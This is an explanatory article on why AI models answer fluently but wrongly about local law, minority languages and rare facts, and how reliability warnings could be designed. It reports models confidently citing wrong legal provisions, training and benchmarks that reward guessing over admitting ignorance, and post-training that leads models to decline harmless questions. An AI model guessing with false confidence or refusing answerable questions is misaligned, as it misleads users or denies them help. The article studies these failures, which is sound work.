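# How AI models can signal low reliability in thinly documented domains such as local law and minority languages

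## What is a thinly documented domain, and what should a warning about it say?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly from text, and people have written far more about some subjects than others. A thinly documented domain is a subject, place or language with little text in a model's training data. Examples can include the parking rules of a small town, the Yorùbá language and the treatment of a rare disease. Models tend to make more mistakes in these domains but usually write just as fluently. Researchers and developers have tried several ways to warn users about this, including confidence scores, links to sources, careful wording and changes to training.

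An AI model can cite an irrelevant legal provision in the same layout and with the same assurance as a nearly correct one, even for a city as well known as Sydney. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) put everyday legal problems to three commercial models of late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and asked for an answer, the exact provision behind it and a summary of that provision. One Los Angeles question concerned a tenant still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. The reply correctly gave the landlord 21 days, but cited sub-section (g)(1) of the relevant California code instead of (h)(1). A Sydney question concerned a defendant who flees before the final court date. The reply said that the court could issue an arrest warrant and cited section 176(1) of a New South Wales Act on the administration of sentences. That section deals with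 offenders who challenge a parole decision because they think it rested on false information.

The lawyers who marked these replies called them a minor and a major hallucination. A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. Questions of this kind are common. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 1,428 people had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those people, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it, on matters such as tenancy deposits and dismissal.

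### Local law, minority languages and small specialist fields

Local law means the rules that hold in one small state, region, county or city. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) describes how American city and county codes govern zoning, business licences, noise and animals, and how they overlap with state law, so which law controls can depend on the subject. A model may answer correctly from state law and still miss the city rule that decides the matter. Models can make the same mistake in Britain, where Wales and Scotland have different laws on renting a home. In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools and found that they commonly overlooked such regional differences (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*).

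In work on minority languages, the technical term for a thinly documented language is "low-resource", which means that little digital text is available for training and testing. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found no agreed meaning. The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Millions of people speak Quechua, and Assamese has an old and rich literature, yet researchers class both as low-resource. Cherokee, with about 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with about 50,000. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) still found that the criteria vary a lot between studies. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) treats being low-resourced as a state that a language can leave, so the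 label can also go out of date.

Small specialist fields include rare diseases, lower-court procedure and old crafts whose records survive only in handwriting. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) places all of these in the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in the training text, but acknowledges that the field has no single definition of the term. The long tail is made up of individual facts, which can belong to any domain. American history is very well documented but still includes facts that appear only in one county newsletter, while the name of Nigeria's capital appears in a great many sources.

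### Three causes of thinness

Some domains are thinly documented because little was ever written about them, which leaves a model little to learn from. One example is the contract law of Guernsey, an island in the English Channel with its own courts. Collas Crill's *Channel Islands contract law update 2024* (2024) discusses a case in which neither side had a lawyer, so the court had to research the island's contract law itself. The court noted a "remarkable dearth of reported authority".

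In other places the text exists, but it is offline or hard for software to read. American local codes are public, but they are scattered across commercial websites designed for reading one page at a time, and no central register lists which site holds which code. To build their collection, Peskoff and colleagues had to gather about seven million pages from 9,239 cities and counties and convert the page images to text. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) suspect that models answer questions about Nigerian official statistics poorly for a similar reason, because every figure is public but sits in a table inside a PDF report. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that models answered questions on the 2006 census no better than questions on a 2024 survey. This is evidence against recency alone as the cause, although only three questions cover that census.

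The remaining cause is that a similar domain has much more text. A small American state's tenancy law may be online in full but share most of its vocabulary with California's, about which people have written far more. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes the general effect: when two sets of statements share many words, a model gives the answer that belongs to the more common set, even though the question contained the words that mark the rarer one.

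A related error occurs when the question names no place. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 60 prompts on taxes, labour rights and similar topics without specifying a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used an American framework in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, many replies stayed general or compared countries. The study measured what models assume, not what they know, so a model that defaults to American tax rules may still know the Canadian ones well.

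Guernsey has two of these problems at once. The island produces little case law, and Mourant's *Sequana* notes that its lawyers are used to looking to England and Wales to fill the gaps. An English rule in an answer about Guernsey could therefore be a mistake or sound local practice, and a layperson cannot tell which.

The useful advice depends on the cause. If the rule is in an unread PDF, retrieval can help. The model then fetches documents at the time of the question and answers from them, as the chatbot of Alaska's court system does, rather than answering from what it learned in training (closed-book answering). If the model is confusing local law with a neighbour's, naming the place in the question may be enough. If no authority exists on a point of Guernsey law, neither retrieval nor naming the place will help much, and the user needs a local lawyer.

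### Knowing a language and knowing the facts

A model can get a question about Nigeria wrong in Yorùbá because its Yorùbá is weak or because it lacks the facts. Afolabi and colleagues built their test to tell the two apart. Native speakers wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics, and the team asked each one about Nigeria, the UK and the US in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa. Eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered without looking anything up. In English they averaged 49–50% on the UK and the US and 20% on Nigeria. In Yorùbá, the score on Nigeria was another 9 points lower. Most of the shortfall on Nigeria was therefore already present when the questions were in English.

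Letting models reply in English to questions in the Nigerian languages changed the averages by less than 2 points, so trouble phrasing the answer explains little of the result. But the result concerns a narrow kind of fact, since 81 of the 100 Nigerian items come from one survey report.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, supply a counterweight. They tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in English and 13 other languages, on general questions and on questions that need local cultural knowledge. For each kind they estimated ability in the local language minus ability in English, on a log-odds scale. The gap on general questions reflects command of the language. The gap on cultural questions reflects command of the language plus access to local knowledge, so a subtraction isolates the second part:

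knowledge gap = gap on cultural questions − gap on general questions

In Telugu and Nepali, models did worse than in English on both kinds of question, but the average gap was much smaller on cultural questions (−0.27) than on the others (−1.22). The difference between the two is a knowledge gap of +0.95. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The method assumes that a weak command of the language lowers performance equally on both kinds of question, which is plausible but hard to check.

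The two studies are compatible if people write about their culture in their own language but official figures rarely appear in prose in any language. The distinction matters to users because a warning that a model is weaker in Yorùbá may lead them to switch to English, where four in five of the Nigerian figures would still be wrong.

### Warnings about a domain and signals about an answer

A domain-level warning states that a model is less reliable on a whole subject, place or language. Developers can measure that reliability in advance, and users can read the warning before they ask anything. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, comes close to such a warning. It lists 15 languages with scores on a translated general-knowledge test, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The figure for Yorùbá is 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for the smaller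 Claude Haiku 5.5. These scores reflect command of the language and are a poor guide to how well a model knows facts about Nigeria. A percentage of the English score can also make a model look more reliable than it is. On the Nigerian statistics, Claude Opus 5 got 28 of 100 questions right in English and 24 in Yorùbá. It kept 86% of its English score but got about three questions in four wrong in both languages.

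A domain-level warning can mislead because reliability varies within a domain. Afolabi and colleagues also questioned Claude Opus 5 in English about all 54 African countries, and it scored 95.8% on culture, 97.7% on politics and 26.0% on statistics. A warning that the model is "less reliable about Africa" would be false for capitals and presidents, and far too mild for fertility rates. Even an accurate warning about African statistics would leave the user unable to tell which quarter of the figures are correct.

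An answer-level signal indicates how reliable one particular answer is. Curran and colleagues, for instance, asked each question ten times and counted how often the most frequent reply came back word for word. A reply that keeps changing is more suspect. This kind of signal can flag a single answer for checking, but it doesn't show why the answer is doubtful, and it misses any error that the model repeats every time. A familiarity signal falls between a warning about a whole domain and a signal about one answer. It is a pattern in a model's internal activity that shows whether the model has encountered a name or subject before. A model can be familiar with an Act's name and still give the wrong section number.

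### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and says "60% sure" each time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of answers that are right. But it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that good calibration does not guarantee discrimination.

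Two measures put numbers on this. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by the size of the group; lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here are three ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers:

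| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 1 |

In the middle row, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. A user who checks only the five answers marked 40% finds three of the four errors. In the bottom row, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but a user who trusts answers marked "85% sure" will believe four false ones.

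Yona and colleagues report that AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85, so the middle row is roughly what current methods achieve. They also simulated abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure. At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration in a thin domain. Suppose 100 answers are each labelled "80% sure", with 90 about American federal law and 10 about Guernsey law. If 76 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 are right, the stated confidence matches the overall accuracy of 80% but is twice the 40% accuracy for Guernsey. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that calibration hold within each of many groups, such as topics or languages, as well as on average.

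### Four tests for a warning

A good warning is true and specific, appears only when it is needed, and tells the user what to do next.

Checking whether a warning is true requires measuring how the model in use performs on the kind of question being asked. A warning that a model's Yorùbá is poor, though fair for an older model, may be nearly false for Claude Fable 5.2, at least on general knowledge.

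The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true but not specific. It would have applied equally to the Los Angeles reply, which was off by one sub-section, and to the Sydney reply, which cited the wrong law. A specific warning has to name the place, the subject or the part of the answer that is in doubt. Wang and Suresh similarly propose that when a model assumes a country, it should name that country at the start of the reply.

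Warnings also lose their value when they appear everywhere. A hedge is a phrase such as "probably" or "I am not certain" that weakens a claim. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that hedges every answer to the same degree gives no signal. They want hedges to match the model's own uncertainty, a property they call faithful uncertainty. Questions to the user can also be overused. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the user's location when it is missing and matters, but they warn that frequent requests burden the newcomers who most need help.

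The Which? testers were surprised by how rarely the tools advised them to consult a professional on legal and financial questions, though Google told them that Gemini does recommend it on sensitive topics. Users seem willing to look further. In the JUSTICE survey, only 6% of those who took a legal problem to a chatbot relied on it alone, and the average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources. A usable warning for the Sydney defendant might have read, "I may have the wrong section here. Look up section 176 on the New South Wales legislation website before you rely on it."

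## Why do models answer fluently where they know little?

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, each time favouring text that fits what came before. It learns what fits during pretraining, by predicting enormous amounts of text. Further training (post-training) then turns it into an assistant. Neither stage reliably checks whether the model has been trained on enough text about a subject to answer. A model can therefore write about a small town's by-law in good legal English even if it learned the by-law badly or never encountered it.

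### Fewer documents, more wrong answers

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many training documents deal with it. To count those documents in 2.1 terabytes of text, the researchers used entity linking, in which software recognises names in a text and matches each one to a database entry. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

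The count is rough, since 33% of the 300 matched documents the team read contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. But counting documents that contain both names predicts accuracy better than counting those that contain either name alone. For questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about Dante, or about Florence, would not have predicted accuracy. By the same logic, a large amount of text about Sydney helps little with one section of a New South Wales Act unless that text connects the two.

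The largest model in the main tests was BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly ten documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when 10,000 were. The rare questions were not harder in themselves. On a second set of questions, people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents.

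To test for causation, the team trained a smaller model of 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those that had few, which the first model already answered badly. The second model also had less training overall, which may explain some of the drop, but the result is good evidence that training on more relevant documents makes a model's answers more accurate.

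Larger models did better. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B got more than four times as many answers right as the 560-million-parameter version. On questions with few relevant documents, accuracy rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in model size. Extending that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives a lower figure of 10<sup>15</sup>. They also doubted that collecting more web text would help much, because five separately built collections covered the same facts in very similar proportions.

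### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

This has changed with newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article up to where the fact appears and asking it to supply the rest. They then checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis first played. The researchers counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

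GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages (94.5%) as from the most visited fifth (99.5%), but it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. When the model could write out intermediate thoughts before answering, recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

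The estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> parameters therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, since developers are likely to prioritise it in training. A county's noise ordinance may not be in the training text at all, and extra thinking helps much less with facts that models have not stored. It recovered 5–20% of those facts, compared with 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

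The survey by Badhe and colleagues collects explanations for both kinds of failure from many separate studies. Each training document shifts the parameters slightly, so a rare fact produces few shifts, and later updates from common material can overwrite them. Models also represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and this harms rare features most. Common generation settings discard the least likely next words, which may include the right answer to an obscure question. The survey does not measure how much each cause contributes.

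### Languages split into small pieces

Some languages have a further disadvantage because of how models split text. Models read text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Software typically builds this list by merging the letter sequences that occur most often in the training text, much of which is English, so a common English word usually gets its own token. Badhe and colleagues report that words in low-resource languages, and rare names in any language, often break into many fragments.

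*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an English example of the errors this can cause. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model may receive the word as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

Splitting words into fragments does wider damage in low-resource languages. A fragment carries little meaning, so a model needs more examples to learn the word, and these languages have the fewest. The same word can also split in more than one way, and the model may treat each version as a different input. Badhe and colleagues name Amharic and Sepedi as languages in which complex word forms make the shortage of text worse, but they do not separate the effect of tokenisation from that of the shortage. Tokenisation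 also cannot explain most of the errors on Nigerian statistics, because models got those wrong in English too.

### What facts seen only once imply

Suppose a model reads many statements about birthdays, and 40% of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 40% of further such statements would give a birthday the model has not seen. A model that imitates its training text will write statements like these about as often as they occur. But it can't tell which of 365 dates is right, so nearly all of them will be false.

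Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a proof. Kalai and colleagues then extended it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, their version gives:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model and the training text give to the answers the model rates above a certain threshold. It does not measure confidence the model states in words, such as "80% sure". Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better by simply rescaling its probabilities.

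The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask each question as often as it appears there. It also assumes that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Real text contains mistakes, which would tend to raise the error rate.

The share s is a fraction of statements, not of distinct facts. If ten statements give one fact six times and four other facts once each, s is 40%, even though four of the five facts are rare.

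Now take two domains, one with s at 5% and the other at 40%, and treat each as a training set of its own. Assume that δ is zero and that every question has a great many possible wrong answers. With unlimited examples, the minimum error rates are simply 5% and 40%. With fewer examples, the term containing N takes away part of the guarantee:

| Training examples in the domain | Amount subtracted | Minimum error if 5% appear once | Minimum error if 40% appear once |
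|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| 1 million | 12 points | none | 28% |
| 10,000 | 90 points | none | none |

The formula guarantees nothing for a domain of 10,000 examples, and many thinly documented domains may be that small. This is a weakness of the proof, not evidence that models do well in those domains. The 2023 version subtracts only about 7 points at 10,000 examples. However, it covers text that a model writes without being asked a question, and it also subtracts another amount, which is small only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

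The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern. A birthday is arbitrary, but the sum of two numbers is not, because a model can learn the rule for adding. In law, a court's filing fee or a section number is nearly arbitrary. A model can more easily guess from other places' laws whether a landlord must give notice at all. The argument also doesn't cover facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that the titles of books and articles usually do, so a model that invents references must have some other problem, such as limited capacity.

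The framework also excludes unwritten local rules because, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, it counts as a "fact" only what the source of the training text might contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, hallucinations rose from about 0% to about 50% of the output. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. The repetition also made the models less well calibrated, which fits the formula, since greater miscalibration (a larger δ) permits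 fewer errors.

A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. A more useful model could answer a list of questions it has mastered and decline the rest. The minimum would not apply to either model, because neither would imitate ordinary text, in which people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday. In the formula, δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which come straight out of pretraining.

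### Why the wrong answer still reads well

Models learn grammar from far more text than they learn many local facts from. Nearly every English document contains examples of English grammar, and judgments, statutes and legal blogs show what a citation looks like, but a particular court's filing fee may appear on only one page. A model can therefore learn thoroughly how to phrase an answer about the fee without learning the amount.

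Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different, believable title on algorithms or machine learning, with a university and a year. None had the right title or year. The team also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

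Training can also favour the typical answer over the true one. Badhe and colleagues give the example of predicting the occupation of a person born in eighteenth-century France. A model that predicts "peasant" will be right more often than one that names a rarer occupation, so it can reduce its average error without learning anything about the individual. Similarly, a model trained on many tenancy laws might fill a gap in its knowledge with a common notice period. Readers would have little reason to object, because the answer is what they expect.

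### The rule of a better documented place

Sometimes the typical answer is another place's law. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* measured how this kind of substitution increases as one pattern becomes more common than another. The researchers trained models on artificial sentences that shared most of their words but had different endings, with one version between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. Each time this ratio doubled, the rate at which the common ending replaced the rare one rose by about the same amount.

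Substitution also became more frequent as the distinguishing words made up a smaller share of the sentence. In "What notice must a landlord give to end a monthly tenancy in Vermont?", only one of the thirteen words identifies the place.

In these experiments, larger models made the error more often. They could still know more rare facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues counted right answers, while this study measured how often a common answer displaced a rare one, relative to how well the model had learned the common one. This study's models had at most 13 billion parameters, so size may have a different effect in current systems.

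Wang and Suresh cite cases from outside the laboratory. A Canadian business report from the 2026 tax season describes accountants having to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. A guide to British employment disputes describes chatbots applying foreign law and missing tribunal deadlines.

A follow-up question can help show whether a model assumed the wrong country or gave a more common foreign rule instead of the local one. When the Open University tested chatbots on legal problems in 2024, testers had to follow most questions by asking whether any English law covered the problem. The chatbots then answered from English law, so a wrong assumption about the country was at least partly to blame. Even after this follow-up, most of the chatbots gave incorrect or misleading advice on family and employment questions.

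Some replies in that test described the divorce law that applied in England and Wales before it changed in April 2022. Decades of writing cover the old law, so the models may have substituted it for the current law in the same way that they substituted another country's law. Training text that ended before the change would also produce this error.

A wrong assumption about the place cannot explain all hallucinations, since Curran and colleagues named the city in every question and still found that hallucination rates differed significantly between Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Test designers now plan for such errors. *CrossLex* (2026), which covers the law of China, California and Germany, bases its wrong answer options on recurring errors such as confusing two jurisdictions or swapping their rules.

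### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage a model from admitting that it lacks a fact. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

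When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On 100 questions as hard as the English ones about Nigerian statistics, a typical model that always answered would score 20 despite giving 80 false answers, while one that always declined would score 0. A developer who kept the higher-scoring version would keep the one that guesses. The effect is greatest in thinly documented domains, where models more often lack the answer and must either guess or decline.

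A model with a search tool still has an incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess scores better than admitting it doesn't know. A test that deducted points for wrong answers could remove that incentive.

The argument that test scoring encourages models to guess rests on a proof about the best way to take such tests and a survey of how they are scored. It does not rest on an experiment in which changing the scoring made a model guess less. GPT-4 provides some indirect evidence. Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers, the probabilities it gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Afterwards they matched less closely. This shows that post-training can damage calibration, but not that test scores are the cause.

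Badhe and colleagues describe post-training that discourages guessing. If the reward penalises mistakes, a model may learn to hedge or decline obscure questions, including harmless ones it could have answered. This is compatible with the argument that training rewards guessing, because developers reward different things. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which presents that argument to a general audience, also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. A model's readiness to guess about Guernsey law therefore depends partly on its developer's choices, as well as on how much people have written about the island.

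## How much less accurate are models on local law?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an early large study of legal errors by AI models, tested four 2023 models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) on more than 800,000 questions about American federal court decisions. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. These models are long out of date, but the way their errors varied from court to court is still informative.

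### Higher and lower courts

The team wrote 14 tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest asked for facts printed at the top of a decision, such as the court and the judge. Harder ones asked for something from the text, such as a quotation, and the hardest asked what the dispute was about or what the court decided. The team had no answer key for most of the hardest questions, so they asked each one twice and counted contradictory pairs of answers. This gives a minimum error rate, because it misses mistakes that a model makes both times.

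Most federal cases start in one of 94 district courts. Some go on to one of 13 courts of appeals, and a few reach the Supreme Court. GPT-4 made these errors at the three levels:

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
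| What did the court hold? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all models and checkable tasks, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts. Three of the four models also did worse on citations from the lower courts, but GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Dahl and colleagues did not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, so GPT-4 may have made fewer errors on lower-court citations because it declined to answer more often on obscure cases.

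When asked for a quotation, GPT-4 seems to have declined where it had little information. It gave a false quotation for 31% of Supreme Court cases but only 0.1% of lower-court cases, and the team attributes such low rates mainly to declined answers. Adding three sample answers to the prompt was enough to stop GPT-4 from declining, and the rates rose to 85% for the Supreme Court, 64% for the courts of appeals and 74% for district courts.

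Part of the difference between courts comes from the number of possible answers. The questions included each case's citation, which shows the level of the court. That gives away the answer for the Supreme Court but leaves 94 options for a district court. The team also asked whether cases they had made up were real, a yes-or-no question that avoids this problem. GPT-3.5 said yes for 66% of the invented Supreme Court cases, 80% of the appeals cases and 97% of the district court cases. GPT-4 did far better, at 0%, 3% and 7%, but its error rate also rose from the higher courts to the lower ones.

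Most courts of appeals cover a region, called a circuit. The models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, followed by circuits in the north-east, including New York's. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country. Prominence alone does not explain these results, because the models did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Among district courts, the models did well on those in Hawaii and Idaho as well as New York's, so they do not always do badly on small or remote places.

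### The same problems in three cities

Curran and colleagues based their test questions on 100 posts from a Reddit legal advice forum, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot than questions about who wrote an appeals court opinion. The posts covered housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic, with 25 in each group. They cut each post down to a few neutral sentences, removed obvious clues to where it came from, and set the same problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models answered every version, which produced 900 replies to grade.

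Two lawyers looked up the provision that each reply cited and compared it with the model's summary. They counted a summary as a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects but had some fault, even just a wrong subsection, and as a major one if it was worse than that. Both lawyers graded 201 of the replies, and their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

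| City | Any hallucination | Major only | Any, excluding "no law applies" | Distinct laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% | 62 |

The gap is widest for major errors, which were nearly twice as common in Sydney as in Los Angeles. Minor errors were more common in Los Angeles (21% of replies, against 15% in Sydney). Wrong citations in Los Angeles were more likely to be close to the correct provision, so a user could correct them by reading the neighbouring subsections.

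The headline hallucination rates are slightly low because the lawyers did not count it as a hallucination when a model replied that no written law applied. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this reply about a quarter of the time. Excluding all such replies raises every city's rate by four to seven points but does not change the order of the cities. However, the lawyers graded the cited law and its summary, not the advice, so some replies with a bad citation may still have told the user the right thing to do.

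Only 0.5% of replies cited a law that did not exist. Nearly all the wrong replies cited a real law but gave the wrong section number or misstated what the section says. A user who checked only that the law exists would therefore miss most of the errors.

### Does the amount of text explain the gap?

Curran and colleagues suspect that models are more accurate on a place's law when their training data includes more text about it. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so there are probably more legal websites and blog posts about Californian law. The researchers could not check this because the companies that build the models do not disclose their training data.

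Their best evidence comes from within Sydney. Australia's Fair Work Act is a federal law covering employment, while the Residential Tenancies Act applies only in New South Wales. The models cited them about equally often, 33 and 32 times, but made errors in 39% of the replies that cited the employment act and in every reply that cited the tenancy act.

This comparison is limited because housing was also the worst subject in Los Angeles (55%) and London (61%). Tenancy law may be harder to summarise than other subjects. But housing in Sydney was much worse, at 79%, and most of those errors were major. On employment, Sydney's 41% was about the same as the 43% in Los Angeles, so a single warning covering every subject in Sydney would have been misleading.

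How a place organises its laws could also affect accuracy. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, so one code covers most family questions, while a Londoner's family problem might fall under any of several Acts. This may be why the Los Angeles replies drew on half as many laws as the London ones. But the number of laws cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy, because Sydney's replies drew on fewer laws than London's and were still worse. Relying on a single Act did not help with Sydney's tenancy questions either.

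In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free or open models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. The questions covered the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has been written about extensively, and Saudi Arabia's more recent Personal Data Protection Law. The models named the right GDPR article 94–100% of the time and the right Saudi article 7–40% of the time, even though a guess should be more likely to be right for the Saudi law, which has only 43 articles to the GDPR's 99.

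Alrajeh asked every question in both Arabic and English, and neither language consistently produced better answers. Switching to English would therefore do little to help a compliance officer in Riyadh or a user asking about Nigerian statistics.

The models could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. On trick questions with no valid answer, they did so 89% of the time for the GDPR but only 50% of the time for the Saudi law, which they knew less well. The sample is small because usage limits cut the number of replies from a planned 720 to 372, but the difference is far too large to be sampling error.

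In 15 trick questions about rights that have a well-known GDPR article number, the models chose the wrong Saudi article, often one numbered within three of the right one. No model gave the GDPR number, so the errors do not appear to be borrowed from European law. Such a mistake is hard for a layperson to spot because the number looks plausible.

### Newer models answering from memory

Some errors match the law of another place. Each American state has its own income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the limits for pregnancy, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models had no search and used little or no reasoning.

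Claude got 59% of the pregnancy limits right, 48% of the infant limits and 21% of the parent limits. GPT-5.6 Sol got 57%, 68% and 28%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit, 405% of the federal poverty level, for infants in New Mexico.

Such mix-ups are easy to overcount. Claude gave 41% for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng therefore checked each wrong answer against the state's earlier limits and other ways of stating the same limit before attributing it to confusion with another state. This reduced the number of consistent mix-ups from 37 to 10 for Claude and from 47 to 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 153 questions each.

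For parents, the most common consistent error was an out-of-date figure from the right state. A warning to check the year would have helped those users more than a warning that the figure might be from the wrong state. Both models might also have scored higher with reasoning switched on, since Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts.

The best models now do fairly well on national law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without search on 1,042 questions reviewed by legal experts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 58% for Command R, a 2024 model, to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

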